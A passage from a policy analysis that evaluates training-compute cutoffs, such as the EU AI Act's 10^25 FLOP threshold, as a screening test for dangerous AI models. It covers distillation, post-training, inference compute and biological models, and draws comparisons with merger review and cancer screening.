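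Wollmann estimates that the change also led to about 324 more same-industry mergers a year among the newly exempt deals, and he attributes effectively all of the increase to companies responding to weaker scrutiny.

Wollmann does not show that these mergers did any harm. Stapp (2019) makes this his main criticism in *New Paper Reveals "Stealth" Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden*. Two firms with the same industry code may not compete, since the codes are often at least ten times broader than the markets that matter in competition cases. And the authorities blocked so few mergers, about 13 a year before the change and 9 after, that the data can't be used to tell whether harmful deals escaped. The equivalent for a compute screen would be counting the models that were never examined without knowing how many of them were dangerous.

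Wollmann's later study, *How to Get Away with Merger*, fills part of the gap for one industry. It examined about 4,000 changes of ownership at US dialysis clinics between 1996 and 2017, around half of which were exempt from notification. When a deal would have left a local market highly concentrated, the authorities made the buyer give up the clinic in up to 90% of reportable cases and almost none of the exempt ones. After exempt deals that greatly increased local concentration, patients' survival rate fell by 2 percentage points from 86%, and their hospitalisation rate rose by 4 points from 64%. This is the best evidence that a size cutoff lets harmful deals through, but it may not hold everywhere, since economists who studied hospital mergers found no difference in average price increases between reported and unreported deals.

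The 2019 study also left out deals without a published price, which make up about 60% of all deals in a similar sample. Wollmann later found, in *Strategic announcements of nonreportable mergers*, that such deals grew by nearly 50% relative to deals with a published price after the threshold went up. Law firms warn clients that a public announcement can alert the authorities to an exempt merger, so some companies probably kept quiet on purpose. Outside information about misses can get worse when the people concerned have a reason to avoid attention.

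### Patients and developers

Developers decide how much compute to use, they know the cutoff, and staying below it saves them the cost and delay of an evaluation. Companies planning a merger can similarly structure a deal to stay below the threshold for review. A patient being screened for cancer can't decide to have less blood in a stool sample than the cutoff, and would have no reason to want to, since the test is for her benefit.

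Companies seem to respond to the merger threshold. In *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition*, Kepler, Naiker and Stewart found about 40% more deals than expected just below it, although the law forbids companies to manipulate a deal's value to avoid notification. *The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act at Fifty* links the 2001 change with a shift towards same-industry deals, repeat buyers and larger deals, so companies did more than shrink their purchases to fit under the threshold.

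A developer who stays below a compute cutoff is not necessarily hiding anything. If a dangerous capability required more compute than the cutoff allows, every model below it would be harmless, and developers who trained smaller models to avoid an evaluation would be making the world safer. Staying below the cutoff becomes a problem when a developer can do so and still build a model with the capability. The rule then causes some of the missed models, and their number can grow as developers adapt.

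This also limits what a regulator can learn from past models. A compute screen that would have flagged 80% of the dangerous models trained before the law existed may flag fewer of those trained after it, whereas a stool test that found 67% of cancers in one large study will probably find a similar share next year.

### How a missed model could come to light

The closest thing to an interval cancer would be a serious incident that investigators trace to a model below the cutoff, such as an attack on a power grid that the attackers could not have carried out without it. Independent researchers could also find a dangerous capability in an open-weight model, one whose published parameters anyone can download and run.

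Incidents are a poor way to find dangerous models that the first test missed. A dangerous capability has no visible effect until somebody uses it, and anyone who uses it to commit a crime has good reason to hide which model helped. Investigators who did identify the model would still have to show that it made a difference, because the attackers might have succeeded with a search engine. A few years without an incident therefore don't rule out several dangerous models below the cutoff. Using incidents to measure the screen's sensitivity also means waiting for the harm that the screen is supposed to prevent.

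Independent evaluations can reveal a miss without anyone getting hurt, and a positive result from competent testers would be strong evidence. But outsiders can examine a model thoroughly only if they can run and modify it. If a company offers its model only as an online service, outsiders have to work around its safeguards, and if it uses the model only internally, they can't test it at all. Even among open-weight models, researchers are likely to concentrate on the famous ones. A negative result may mean only that the testers lacked the skill or time to bring the capability out.

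Investigators would also have to determine whether the model was already dangerous at the first test, much as reviewers of old mammograms check whether a cancer was already there. The model may have become dangerous later through fine-tuning or new tools. Testers can usually go back to the original release of an open-weight model, but for other models they need the developer to have kept the old version and be willing to share it.

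A missed model may also be discovered too late to do much about it. Stapp describes a gas company that bought its only potential rival. The government's challenge took 17 years and seven trips to the Supreme Court. Courts can still order a company to sell what it bought after such a delay, but nobody can recall an open-weight model from everyone who has downloaded it.

If only some misses come to light, the screen will look better than it is. Let r be the share of missed dangerous models that someone eventually discovers, and suppose that the evaluation of flagged models is perfect. Then:

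Apparent sensitivity = Se1 / (Se1 + r × (1 − Se1))

With r at 25%, a screen that flags 80% of dangerous models appears to flag 94%, and one that flags only 40% appears to flag 73%. These are averages, and with few models the result can vary a lot by chance. If each of the four missed models in the invented example has a 25% chance of discovery, independently of the others, there is a 32% chance that none is discovered. The regulator would then calculate a sensitivity of 100%, the same figure it would get if nobody had looked for missed models.

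## How can a general-purpose model be highly capable below the cutoff?

A model's capability depends on more than its own training compute. Developers can also make a model more capable by improving their methods, training it on other models' output, training it further in selected skills, starting from existing parameters and letting the finished model run longer on each task. AI companies do all of this routinely, mostly because computing is expensive, and would do so even if no law mentioned compute. A cutoff gives them another reason, and Erben and colleagues warn that it could steer research towards methods that need less compute.

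### Better algorithms and data

The compute needed for a given capability falls every year as developers find better ways to train. Some improvements make each operation more useful, for instance by removing repetitive or badly written text from the training data. Others reduce the number of operations. A mixture-of-experts model, for example, contains many sub-networks but uses only a few for each token. Training one that has a trillion parameters but uses 50 billion at a time on 20 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is under the European cutoff. A dense model with a trillion parameters would need 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP for the same data. The dense model would probably be better, but developers choose mixture-of-experts designs because they give more capability for the same compute.

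A highly capable model can fall below the cutoff even when its training compute is counted correctly, because training with 10^25 FLOP now produces a more capable model than it did when lawmakers chose that number.

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, puts the fall in the compute needed for a given capability at about threefold a year, citing work by Ho and colleagues. Other published estimates are about 6× and 16× a year. If the required compute falls by a factor of r each year, it falls tenfold in 1 / log10(r) years. For a capability that takes 10^25 FLOP today, the three rates give:

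| Yearly fall | Needed after 1 year | Needed after 2 years | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 3× | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 2.1 years |
| 6× | 1.7 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^23 | 1.3 years |
| 16× | 6.3 × 10^23 | 3.9 × 10^22 | 0.8 years |

Estimates can differ this much partly because researchers measure capability in different ways. Some use loss, and others use scores on tests of mathematics or programming, which can rise a great deal with little extra compute. Erben and colleagues give the example of GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Models once needed about 34 billion parameters to solve 80% of them. Extra training on artificial data later raised the score of a model with 1.3 billion parameters from 45% to 68%, using about 2% as much compute as its original training. The gain in efficiency on that test was very large, but the gain in general capability was probably much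 smaller, because small models seem less able than large ones to reason across different subjects.

The estimated rate of progress also depends on the period studied, since breakthroughs tend to come suddenly. If a new method cuts the required compute tenfold in one year, the rate for that year alone is 10× per year, but including two years without progress lowers it to about 2.2×. Estimates based on small models may also be wrong for large ones. To check, researchers would have to repeat the largest training runs with older methods, which Erben and colleagues consider prohibitively expensive.

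A rate of 3× is probably too slow for a safety screen, because it describes progress in pre-training and developers gain a lot of capability afterwards. A rate of 16× could be right for some dangerous skills and far too high for others.

A regulator could not easily slow this progress by watching or limiting large training runs. Barnett catalogued 36 pre-training innovations used in two leading open-weight models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated how much compute each one had taken to develop. About half would have been possible under a limit equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, a language model from 2019, or under a limit of eight H100 chips. Nine of the 36 needed almost no compute because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation. The compute estimates cover only the published experiments. Including failed attempts and later checks on large models would raise them,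 though researchers short of compute could have found ways to use less.

None of this research counts toward a model's total training compute. The European Commission's guidelines exclude compute that improves a model only through what people learned from using that compute, such as compute spent on experiments that lead to a more efficient training method.

### Distillation

In distillation, a developer trains a model, called the student, to imitate another, usually larger model, called the teacher. The teacher may write answers to many questions, and the student then trains on those answers. The student can also learn from the probabilities the teacher assigned to every possible next token, which contain more information than the chosen token alone. Either way, the student gets cleaner and better-targeted material than ordinary web pages, and it can learn in a short training run some of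 what the teacher learned in a very long one.

How much compute the student used depends on the counting rule. Suppose that a teacher with 500 billion parameters took 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP to train. It now writes 1 trillion tokens of text for a student with 30 billion parameters, which trains on this text and on 9 trillion tokens from elsewhere:

| What the total includes | Student's training compute |
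|---|---:|
| Training the student | 1.8 × 10^24 |
| Also running the teacher to write the text | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| Also training the teacher | 4.8 × 10^25 |

Only the last total is above the European cutoff, and the European Commission does not require it because its guidelines exempt the compute used to train the teacher. Developers must count the compute the teacher uses to generate text, including text they discard, unless the text is publicly accessible. If the teacher in the example wrote 10 trillion tokens and the developer kept only the best tenth, the total would be about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP and the student would be flagged. If the developer then published the text, the generation would apparently no longer count, and the total would drop back to 1.8 × 10^24.

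The Commission's annex states explicitly that a distilled model's compute total need not include the teacher's training. A legal summary, Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), says the original model's compute does count towards a distilled version. However, it is discussing whether the smaller version is a general-purpose model at all, which has a much lower threshold than 10^25.

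Erben and colleagues would count even less. They recommend excluding the compute used to generate any text that other developers could reuse, even if the text is private, because they regard this as making a dataset rather than training a model. They would count the compute used to run the teacher when its output is useful only for training that student. They acknowledge that this fits awkwardly with the AI Act, which counts the generation of synthetic data.

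Their practical reasons are good. An auditor can't easily tell whether a dataset contains text from a model, let alone which model. One public dataset, UltraFeedback, drew on 17 models, many of them from companies that have not disclosed their compute. A developer that distils a competitor's model through its online service doesn't know how many parameters that model has, so it can't work out how much compute was used to run it.

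Adding the teacher's training compute to the student's would catch more capable students, but it would also flag every small model that had learned from a large one, including one built to summarise emails on a phone. A regulator might want to count only the part of the teacher's compute that the student benefited from, but Erben and colleagues see no reliable way to calculate that part.

### Reinforcement learning and other post-training

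After pre-training, developers train a model further to make it more useful. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, it attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Reinforcement learning works especially well for mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer.

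A regulator who followed Heim and Koessler's 2024 advice to count only pre-training would leave all of this out. One reason they gave was that companies fine-tune the same model many times, and measuring every version again would be a heavy burden. They estimated that fine-tuning usually takes 1% of the compute used for pre-training. The highest figure they knew of was 14%, apart from a small robotics model at about 200%.

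A year later, Erben and colleagues, including Heim, recommended the opposite. They would count every computation that directly changes the final model's parameters, and any that produces training material specific to the model at that stage of training, such as the model's own attempts at tasks during reinforcement learning.

Those attempts can require far more compute than learning from them. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to choose each move and about 10^11 FLOP to learn from it. A regulator who counted only the compute used to update its parameters would have missed more than 99% of the total.

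Developers publish little about how much compute they now use for post-training. The main public figure is the estimate of 20% for DeepSeek's R1, and Erben and colleagues say that a year earlier they would not have expected such a large share. When they wrote in 2025, DeepSeek was the only developer of such reasoning models that had shared detailed information. R1 is a single model from January 2025, so it is a poor basis for estimating how much compute other companies use in late 2026.

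Erben and colleagues also propose that developers need not track minor techniques in detail, unless the regulator asks, when those techniques together use less than 20% of total compute. This keeps the paperwork manageable, and a 20% error rarely matters for a cutoff. But techniques that use little compute can still greatly increase a model's capability.

Including post-training in the total can therefore still leave a highly capable model below the cutoff. Take a model with 6 × 10^24 FLOP of pre-training. If post-training makes up 20% of its total, as with R1, the total is 7.5 × 10^24, still below the European cutoff of 10^25. Post-training would have to make up 40% of the total for the model to reach the cutoff. Yet if the improvements are worth a fivefold increase in compute, the low end of the gains that Heim and Koessler consider possible, the model performs like one trained with 3 ×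 10^25 FLOP. A complete count would flag such a model only if post-training used a lot of compute or pre-training had already brought the total close to the cutoff.

Erben and colleagues give an extreme example from Tülu 405B, a model whose developers published their methods. One step, which taught the model to prefer better answers, took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, compared with 4 × 10^25 for the original training. It raised the average test score only from 58.2 to 61.2, but they note that techniques that use so little compute can produce much larger gains in specific capabilities that matter for safety.

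### Building on existing models

Developers often start from a model that someone else has trained. They may continue training it on new data, or add layers and train the larger model. They can also merge models. For example, if two copies of a model are fine-tuned separately, one on mathematics and one on programming, averaging their parameters can produce a single model with some of both skills.

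A developer that builds on an existing model but counts only its own training compute will report too low a figure. If an open-weight model took 8 × 10^24 FLOP to train and another company trains it further with 4 × 10^24, the resulting model took 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP in total, although neither company reached the European cutoff alone. The European Commission requires developers to include the compute behind any parameters they reuse or merge. To do so, the second company must know or estimate how much compute the first one used.

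The full sum can also be too high. Erben and colleagues point out that merging two models doesn't make the result twice as capable. For merged models with a shared ancestor, they would count the ancestor's training compute once, then add the compute used to train each copy separately. For a mixture-of-experts model assembled from existing models, they would count only the compute of the largest one. Under that rule, a model made from four others of 4 × 10^24 FLOP each counts as 4 × 10^24 FLOP instead of the full 1.6 × 10^25. They concede that a developer could use the rule to hide compute, but in 2025 they had no evidence that this was becoming common.

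Compute also affects who has duties for a modified model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes its provider, and takes on a provider's duties, only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. This spares thousands of companies that make small adjustments, but the threshold applies regardless of how much a modification changes the model's capability.

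### Inference compute, tools and agent software

A model can also become more capable without any further training. Inference compute is the computation spent when a finished model runs, and a user can increase it by letting the model reason at greater length or attempt a task many times. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, the attempts are independent, and the user can recognise a correct solution. The chance of at least one success in N attempts is:

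P(success) = 1 − 0.95^N

This gives a 40% chance of at least one success in 10 attempts and 92% in 50. As with repeated medical screening, repetition doesn't help with systematic failures, such as when the model lacks the necessary knowledge. The user must also be able to tell which attempt worked. That is easy for someone trying to break into a computer, who either gets in or doesn't, but much harder for someone with fifty different laboratory protocols.

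The extra computation can be tiny compared with training. A model that uses 50 billion parameters for each token needs about 10^11 FLOP to produce one, or 10^15 for an answer of 10,000 tokens. A thousand such answers take 10^18 FLOP, which an H100 chip at full speed could do in about 17 minutes. Training the model on 20 trillion tokens took 6 million times as much. Giving every customer a thousand attempts at every question would be very expensive, but one determined attacker could afford to make that many.

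Tools and agent software also add capability. A model that makes mistakes in long calculations can write and run a program to do them instead. Agent software gives the model a goal, carries out the actions the model chooses, returns the results and keeps notes, so the model can work through a task with hundreds of steps. Ansari (2026) argues in *Beyond Training* that the capability of such a system lies in the software as much as in the model.

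No law that Ansari reviews counts inference compute towards its cutoff. As an illustration, he suggests that a capability needing 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10^24 in one that samples repeatedly or reasons for longer. He does not measure this hundredfold reduction, and the true figure surely varies by task.

Erben and colleagues leave inference compute out of their count. They argue that the people who use a model add most of it, so a cutoff aimed at developers shouldn't include it. They would count it only when a developer uses it during training, as with AlphaGo Zero. They take a similar view of systems that send each question to whichever of several models answers it best. Such a system doesn't change any model's parameters, and they think it is unlikely to have dangerous capabilities that none of its models has.

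### What a better count can repair

The Joint Research Centre study and the Commission's guidelines agree on most of what belongs in a model's cumulative compute:

| Computation | Erben and colleagues | European Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counted | Counted |
| Generating text for training | Not counted if reusable | Counted unless public |
| Training a teacher for distillation | Not counted | Not counted |
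| Merging models | Shared ancestor counted once, then each copy's extra training | Counted |
| Assembling a mixture-of-experts model from existing models | Largest model only | Counted |
| Research and failed experiments | Not counted | Not counted |
| Inference after release | Not counted | Not counted |

A regulator could catch some of the missed models by changing these rules. It could add a teacher's training compute to the student's total, count all the compute used for reinforcement learning, and require developers to include the compute used to train any parameters they reuse. Each change would flag more models, some of them harmless. The changes would help most with reused models, where the missing compute is large and went into parameters the new model contains, and least with post-training, since some of the most effective techniques use almost no compute.

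No rule for counting training compute can account for better algorithms or for inference. If two developers each use 6 × 10^24 FLOP, the one with the better method will produce a more capable model. The total is also fixed when training ends, before anyone knows what tools a user will connect or how many attempts an attacker will pay for.

Heim and Koessler discuss "effective compute", which adjusts training compute for improvements in algorithms. They consider it a better indicator of risk than raw compute but much harder to measure. Disagreement over how fast algorithms improve each year illustrates the difficulty. After two years, a regulator would multiply the raw figure by 9 if the rate were 3× a year, or by 256 if it were 16×. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP would then count as 9 × 10^24, just below the European cutoff, or 2.6 × 10^26, far above it.

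### Does it matter if the frontier stays above the cutoff?

Defenders of compute cutoffs can reasonably reply that a developer with a better algorithm can use it in a large training run as well as a small one, and that large models also gain from reinforcement learning, tools and longer reasoning. Erben and colleagues observe that companies have generally used efficiency gains to build bigger models instead of spending less on compute. The most capable models have therefore stayed well above the cutoff, even though smaller ones keep improving. Erben and colleagues recommend using the cutoff to find the 10 to 20 most advanced models, rather than to track a particular capability as it comes to require less compute.

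The reply works if the regulator wants to know what the most advanced models can do. It also fits the AI Act, which defines high-impact capabilities relative to those models. A model two years behind them would not meet the definition, so the compute screen correctly excludes it.

Screening by training compute fails if the danger begins at a fixed level of capability. If a model can give an amateur the help needed to make a biological weapon, that help does not become less useful when a better model comes out. Suppose the capability first appears in a leading model trained with 10^26 FLOP, ten times the European cutoff. If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls threefold a year, other developers can reproduce it below the cutoff after 2.1 years. By then, if the training compute of leading models has continued to grow 4.5-fold a year, the largest models use more than 2 × 10^27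 FLOP. The screen still flags every model at the frontier but misses new models below the cutoff that have the dangerous capability.

If the cutoff were tied to the frontier, a model below it could reach a given capability sooner. Erben and colleagues discuss keeping the cutoff at a tenth of the compute used for the largest known model. In the example, the cutoff would start at 10^25 FLOP and rise 4.5-fold a year, while the compute needed for the capability would fall threefold a year. The two would be equal after about 11 months.

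The delay is useful because testers who find a dangerous capability in a leading model know roughly when smaller models may have it, and others can use the time to prepare. Software companies, for example, can fix the flaws such a model can find. Erben and colleagues expect this kind of adaptation to make some capabilities less dangerous over time, as do Heim and Koessler. Adaptation seems more promising for computer security than for biological weapons, because new vaccines and better screening of DNA orders take years. It also assumes that the capability appears first in a model above the cutoff, where testers will see it, and not in a specialised model below it.

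Meanwhile, a growing number of developers can afford such a model. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computation a dollar buys on AI chips doubles every 2.1 years. If the compute required also falls tenfold in that time, matching a 10^26 FLOP training run, which they put at $70 million in 2024, would cost about $3.5 million.

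## Why do specialised models fall below a cutoff set for general ones?

General-purpose models drop below a fixed cutoff as training methods improve, but many specialised models were never near it, because a tool that does one job needs far less training. The cutoffs of 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP fit the scale of large language models, and the scaling laws that justify using compute also describe those models. For other kinds of AI, the cutoffs may be wrong and the link between compute and capability may be weak.

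Biology is the most discussed case. AI already helps researchers design vaccines and drugs, and the same tools might help someone make a virus more transmissible or better at evading immunity.

### Two kinds of biological model

Heim and Koessler distinguish task-specific tools from language models trained on biological data. AlphaFold 2 is a task-specific tool that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence. A biological language model learns patterns in long sequences of DNA or protein, much as a chatbot's underlying model learns patterns in text, and scientists can then adapt it to many tasks. Examples include ESM3, which works with proteins, and Evo 2, which works with DNA.

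According to Heim and Koessler, task-specific tools generally take about 100 times less compute to train than general-purpose models, a figure they credit to other researchers. Many take far less than that. *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, published in February 2026 by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, covers 1,196 models, most of them released since September 2024. Few developers give enough detail to estimate compute, but the available figures run from 10^17 to 10^24 FLOP, so even the largest is only a tenth of the European cutoff.

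Most of these models have between tens of millions and a few billion parameters. By the 6 × P × D rule, training a model with 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens takes about 6 × 10^20 FLOP, which is less than 1/16,000 of the 10^25 cutoff.

### Data and compute

Compute probably predicts capability less well in biology than it does for language models, so a lower cutoff may not solve the problem. Heim and Koessler found little research on scaling laws for either kind of biological model, and they consider data quality much more important for task-specific tools than for general ones. Epoch AI likewise concludes that data limits progress more than compute does, and suspects that compute matters even less for the capabilities that could be misused.

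Useful data is scarce because much of it comes from slow laboratory work. Epoch AI's 2024 report *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* estimates that public databases hold about 7 billion protein sequences, but researchers understand in detail the functions of only a small share of those proteins. The main archive of experimentally determined protein structures had about 213,000 entries and was growing by 6.5% a year. A developer with good measurements of the right property may therefore get more from a small model than a competitor gets from a large one trained on raw sequences.

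Evo 2's developers left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of its training data, and they found that it did poorly on proteins from human viruses, as Homeland Security Newswire's *AI‑Designed Viruses Are a Test of Whether Biosecurity Can Keep Pace* reports. Adding those viruses would hardly have changed the model's training compute but could have made it much more dangerous. Leaving out such data is also weak protection once a developer publishes the model's parameters, because someone else can fine-tune the model on it.

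Recent results give little support to the assumption that larger models are more dangerous. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026), from a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, reports that purpose-built tools still outperform large biological models on specific tasks. The large models also perform poorly on sequences unlike their training data and at predicting the effects of viral mutations.

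### How dangerous are the small ones?

RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* describes an earlier review of 57 leading biological tools. The reviewers rated 13 "Red", meaning high concern, and another 15 "Amber", meaning they should get case-by-case review. Some of the Red tools can predict mutations that may help a pandemic pathogen evade immunity. No known biological tool has come close to the European cutoff of 10^25 FLOP, so the cutoff would probably miss all 13 Red tools.

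However, a Red rating is a reason to examine a tool, not proof that it meets the target condition. Users still have to turn a design into physical material, assemble it correctly and test it. In a recent study that used AI models, including Evo 2, to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, only some of the designs worked in the laboratory. At a January 2026 meeting described by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2026), several participants worried that chatbots would give more people access to dangerous knowledge, while others worried that biological tools would increase what experts could do. Fewer people could cause harm with a tool that only experts can use, but the harm could be worse.

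General-purpose models may weaken that distinction. In *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Centre for the Governance of AI, 2024), Halstead expected that a general model could eventually choose a biological tool, run it and explain the results to a novice. Testers could give a flagged general model such tools and see what the combination can do. These tests would not cover an expert using the same tools, or the tools paired with a general model below the cutoff.

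Few developers have tested biological models for dangerous capabilities. In Epoch AI's database, developers reported a risk-related evaluation before release for about 28 models, or 2.3%. About two-thirds of those are leading general-purpose language models, which leaves roughly nine others among more than 1,100. This lack of testing is partly why there is little evidence of danger from models below the cutoff.

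### The 10^23 line

The revoked US Executive Order 14110 set a general cutoff of 10^26 operations and a lower one of 10^23 for models trained on "primarily biological sequence data". Developers of models above either cutoff had to report to the government.

The clearest case above the biological threshold was xTrimoPGLM-100B, a protein language model from Tsinghua University and the Chinese company BioMap. It has 100 billion parameters and was trained on 1 trillion tokens, so the usual estimate of 6 FLOP per parameter per token gives 6 × 10^23 FLOP. Halstead also lists ESM3 and Galactica, a language model trained mainly on text. Epoch AI thinks the threshold probably didn't cover Galactica, because only a minority of its training data was biological.

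The later model Evo 2 would almost certainly have exceeded the cutoff. It has 40 billion parameters, so training on each trillion DNA letters takes about 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP, and it trained on trillions of letters.

The word "primarily" left a large gap. Epoch AI points out that a general model trained with 10^25 FLOP could learn from every known protein sequence while most of its data was ordinary text. That model would have been below the general cutoff and exempt from the biological one, although it might match or exceed the biological skills of a smaller model that had to report.

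How soon other models would have crossed the cutoff depends on how fast their training compute grew, and that growth has slowed. The 2024 report found that the compute used for biological sequence models had grown 8- to 10-fold a year over six years. At that rate, a model just above 10^22 would have had a successor above the cutoff about a year later. Villalobos and Atanasov, in *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* (2025), used a larger set of more than 360 biological models and found that compute grew rapidly from 2017 to 2021 and then more slowly.

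The number of models a biological cutoff would flag depends heavily on where it is set:

| Cutoff (FLOP) | Biological models above it |
|---|---|
| 10^25 | None known in 2024 |
| 10^23 | One to three in 2024 |
| 10^22 | More than a dozen in 2024 |
| None | 1,196 in the 2026 database, including some general language models |

### Small models in fraud and disinformation

In *Small models, big threats*, RAND researcher Puri (2026) makes a broader case against relying on compute. He looks at general models small enough to run on consumer devices and defines low-compute models as those with fewer than 30 billion parameters. In practice, this size limit keeps most of them below the European cutoff. For example, training a 30-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP.

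Puri collected scores for more than 5,000 open models from a public leaderboard and averaged each model's results on six tests of reasoning, mathematics, knowledge and following instructions. For each date, he took the models that had reached a given average and recorded the 25th percentile of their sizes. By this measure, the size needed for an average of 35% fell about tenfold in a year. Better methods and the compression of larger models both contribute to the trend. Puri acknowledges that developers may tune models to do well on such tests, so the models' real usefulness may have improved less than their scores.

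Puri also estimated the computation needed for four kinds of campaign: disinformation, email fraud, voice-cloning fraud and sexual extortion with faked images. He based their scale on real events, including about 65,000 posts by automated accounts around the Brexit referendum and a 2015 fraud that cost the network equipment company Ubiquiti more than $46 million. He measured how much work a chip does to generate text, images and speech, then ran simulations with different model sizes and amounts of content. He widened the range tenfold in each direction to allow for omitted factors that would raise or lower the estimates.

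A single older data-centre chip or a high-end Apple desktop computer could handle most of the estimated range for each campaign. Ten of the older chips, which Puri says would cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, could handle the highest estimates.

These figures describe inference compute, which a training cutoff can't limit. Writing 65,000 posts of 75 tokens each with a 7-billion-parameter model takes about 7 × 10^16 FLOP, or roughly a minute on an H100 at full speed. The calculation doesn't show that the campaigns would succeed. Puri concedes that nobody has fully proved that models of this size are good enough, but he cites a study in which models with as few as 7 billion parameters were more politically persuasive than a human control group.

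If governments set a compute limit low enough to stop the posts in the example above, it would also stop some legitimate research, such as predicting the structures of 559 proteins, which Puri estimates takes 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP. He goes further and says that every ordinary workload he examined needed more compute than any of the campaigns, so strict limits would block legitimate work first. That seems too strong, because he puts eight hours of call-centre transcription at no more than 10^14 FLOP, far less than the posts.

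### Are these harms part of the target condition?

Screening is meant to find capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Fraud can cause large losses in total, and Puri cites an FBI figure of $2.9 billion lost to business email scams in 2023, but that total comes from many criminals, who could use many different models or none. The Ubiquiti fraud and the Brexit campaign both predate modern chatbots. A small model would make similar campaigns cheaper and perhaps more convincing, but controlling one model would achieve little while thousands of substitutes remained available.

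A compute screen is also of little use for harms like these, which many models can cause. Suppose that 600 of the 1,000 models in the invented population could write a convincing fraudulent email, including all 65 above the cutoff. The screen's sensitivity would be 65 out of 600, or about 11%, and raising it substantially would mean evaluating most models. Most of the harms that Puri simulates are therefore better handled through fraud prevention, policing and rules for online platforms than through the screen.

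Disinformation is harder to classify, because a campaign that changed the result of a national election would be a large-scale harm. Puri describes the Brexit accounts as "thought to have influenced" the vote, which is weak evidence that a campaign of that size can change a result. His own example of a small computation with catastrophic results, designing a deadly pathogen, clearly belongs in the target condition, but he did not simulate it.

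### Separate cutoffs, or rules on use and access

A regulator could set a separate cutoff for each domain, as the executive order did for biology. This keeps the practical advantages of compute. A cutoff of 10^23 operations would also impose little burden, because few models exceed it. But most task-specific tools would remain below it, including some that may be dangerous.

A lower cutoff would affect many more academics. Reaching 10^22 FLOP in a week takes about 53 A100 chips at full speed. A run of that size costs about $7,000 at Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, although Epoch AI's more recent figure for larger runs implies a cost closer to ten times that. A well-funded university laboratory could afford either amount. Universities produce most published biological models, but without compute estimates it is impossible to say how many research groups a cutoff of 10^22 or 10^21 would flag.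 Heim and Koessler warn that a domain-specific cutoff may be impractical if too many developers can reach it, and they are unsure whether one makes sense in biology.

The rules for counting compute could put more models above a cutoff. About one in five models in the 2026 database is a fine-tuned version of another, and 58 of these build on ESM-2, a family of protein language models whose largest member took at least 10^22 FLOP to train. If developers had to include the compute behind parameters they reuse, as the European Commission requires for general models, a version of that largest model that a student adapted to a harmless task in an afternoon would be above a 10^22 FLOP cutoff.

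Flagged biological models would also need a suitable second-stage evaluation. Testers can ask a chatbot for dangerous information that experts already have, but testing whether a biological tool can design a worse virus could produce new dangerous information, and confirming the result might mean making the virus, as Halstead points out. Smith, Rose and colleagues, in *How the UK Government should address the misuse risk*, considered evaluations impractical for these tools and recommended regular reviews of the scientific literature instead. Reviewers can read about a small model as easily as a large one, so screening by compute would add little to that process.

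The other approach is to drop the compute test for narrow models and regulate who can use them and what data they learn from. Rivera (2025), in *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools*, calls compute a poor proxy for the risk of these tools and prefers capability thresholds. Carter, in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, proposes managed access, in which developers control who may use a tool and how. Crook and Pannu (2026) argue for controls on training data, because the type of data largely determines what a biological model can do. More than 100 researchers at a recent conference endorsed such controls.

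These rules target the danger more directly, but someone has to decide which tools and datasets they cover. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (September 2026) sorts biological AI into risk tiers by capability, accessibility and possible consequences, but presents the tiers as a rough guide that nobody has yet validated. Rivera adds that developers can't run managed access well until security experts specify which threats it should prevent, and that the academic groups that commonly build these tools couldn't afford it. Restricting data could slow useful research, a risk that Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) also raises.

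For task-specific tools, rules on access and data look more promising than a compute cutoff, because they can apply to a small model trained on dangerous data. But these rules would mostly affect future releases. Developers have already published the parameters of about 23% of the models in Epoch AI's database, and offer just 3.8% exclusively through an online interface where they could control who uses them.

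## How accurate is training compute as a test?

No known study measures the sensitivity or specificity of a compute cutoff against a stated target condition, so the evidence on accuracy is indirect. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that the AI Act's cutoff rests on the assumption that it separates high-risk models from lower-risk ones. He calls that assumption problematic but gives no error rates.

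To measure the error rates directly, researchers would first have to agree on which capabilities count as dangerous. They would also need compute figures for closed models, but the developers of those models keep the parameters private and rarely publish compute figures. Ansari adds that the EU, the US and the UK have no independent technical means of checking what developers report. Testers would also have to evaluate a large random sample of models below the cutoff. In the invented population, 4 of the 935 unflagged models are dangerous, so testers who evaluated a random 100 of the unflagged models would have a 64% chance of finding none of the four. They would have to evaluate about 410 for a 90% chance of finding at least one.

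### Compute and benchmark scores

Researchers do know something about how well compute predicts test scores, which are the nearest available substitute for capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates a single capability figure for each model and finds that it rises roughly in line with the logarithm of training compute:

C = k × ln(F) + b

Here C is capability, F is training compute and b is the quality of the training methods, which improves over time. Among leading models not distilled from others, k is about 0.168 and b rises by about 0.297 a year. Ten times the compute therefore adds about 0.39 to C, as much as 1.3 years of better methods. Compute should sort models fairly well if they were released within a few months of each other, but it does much worse on a mixture of old and new models, which is what a fixed cutoff is applied to.

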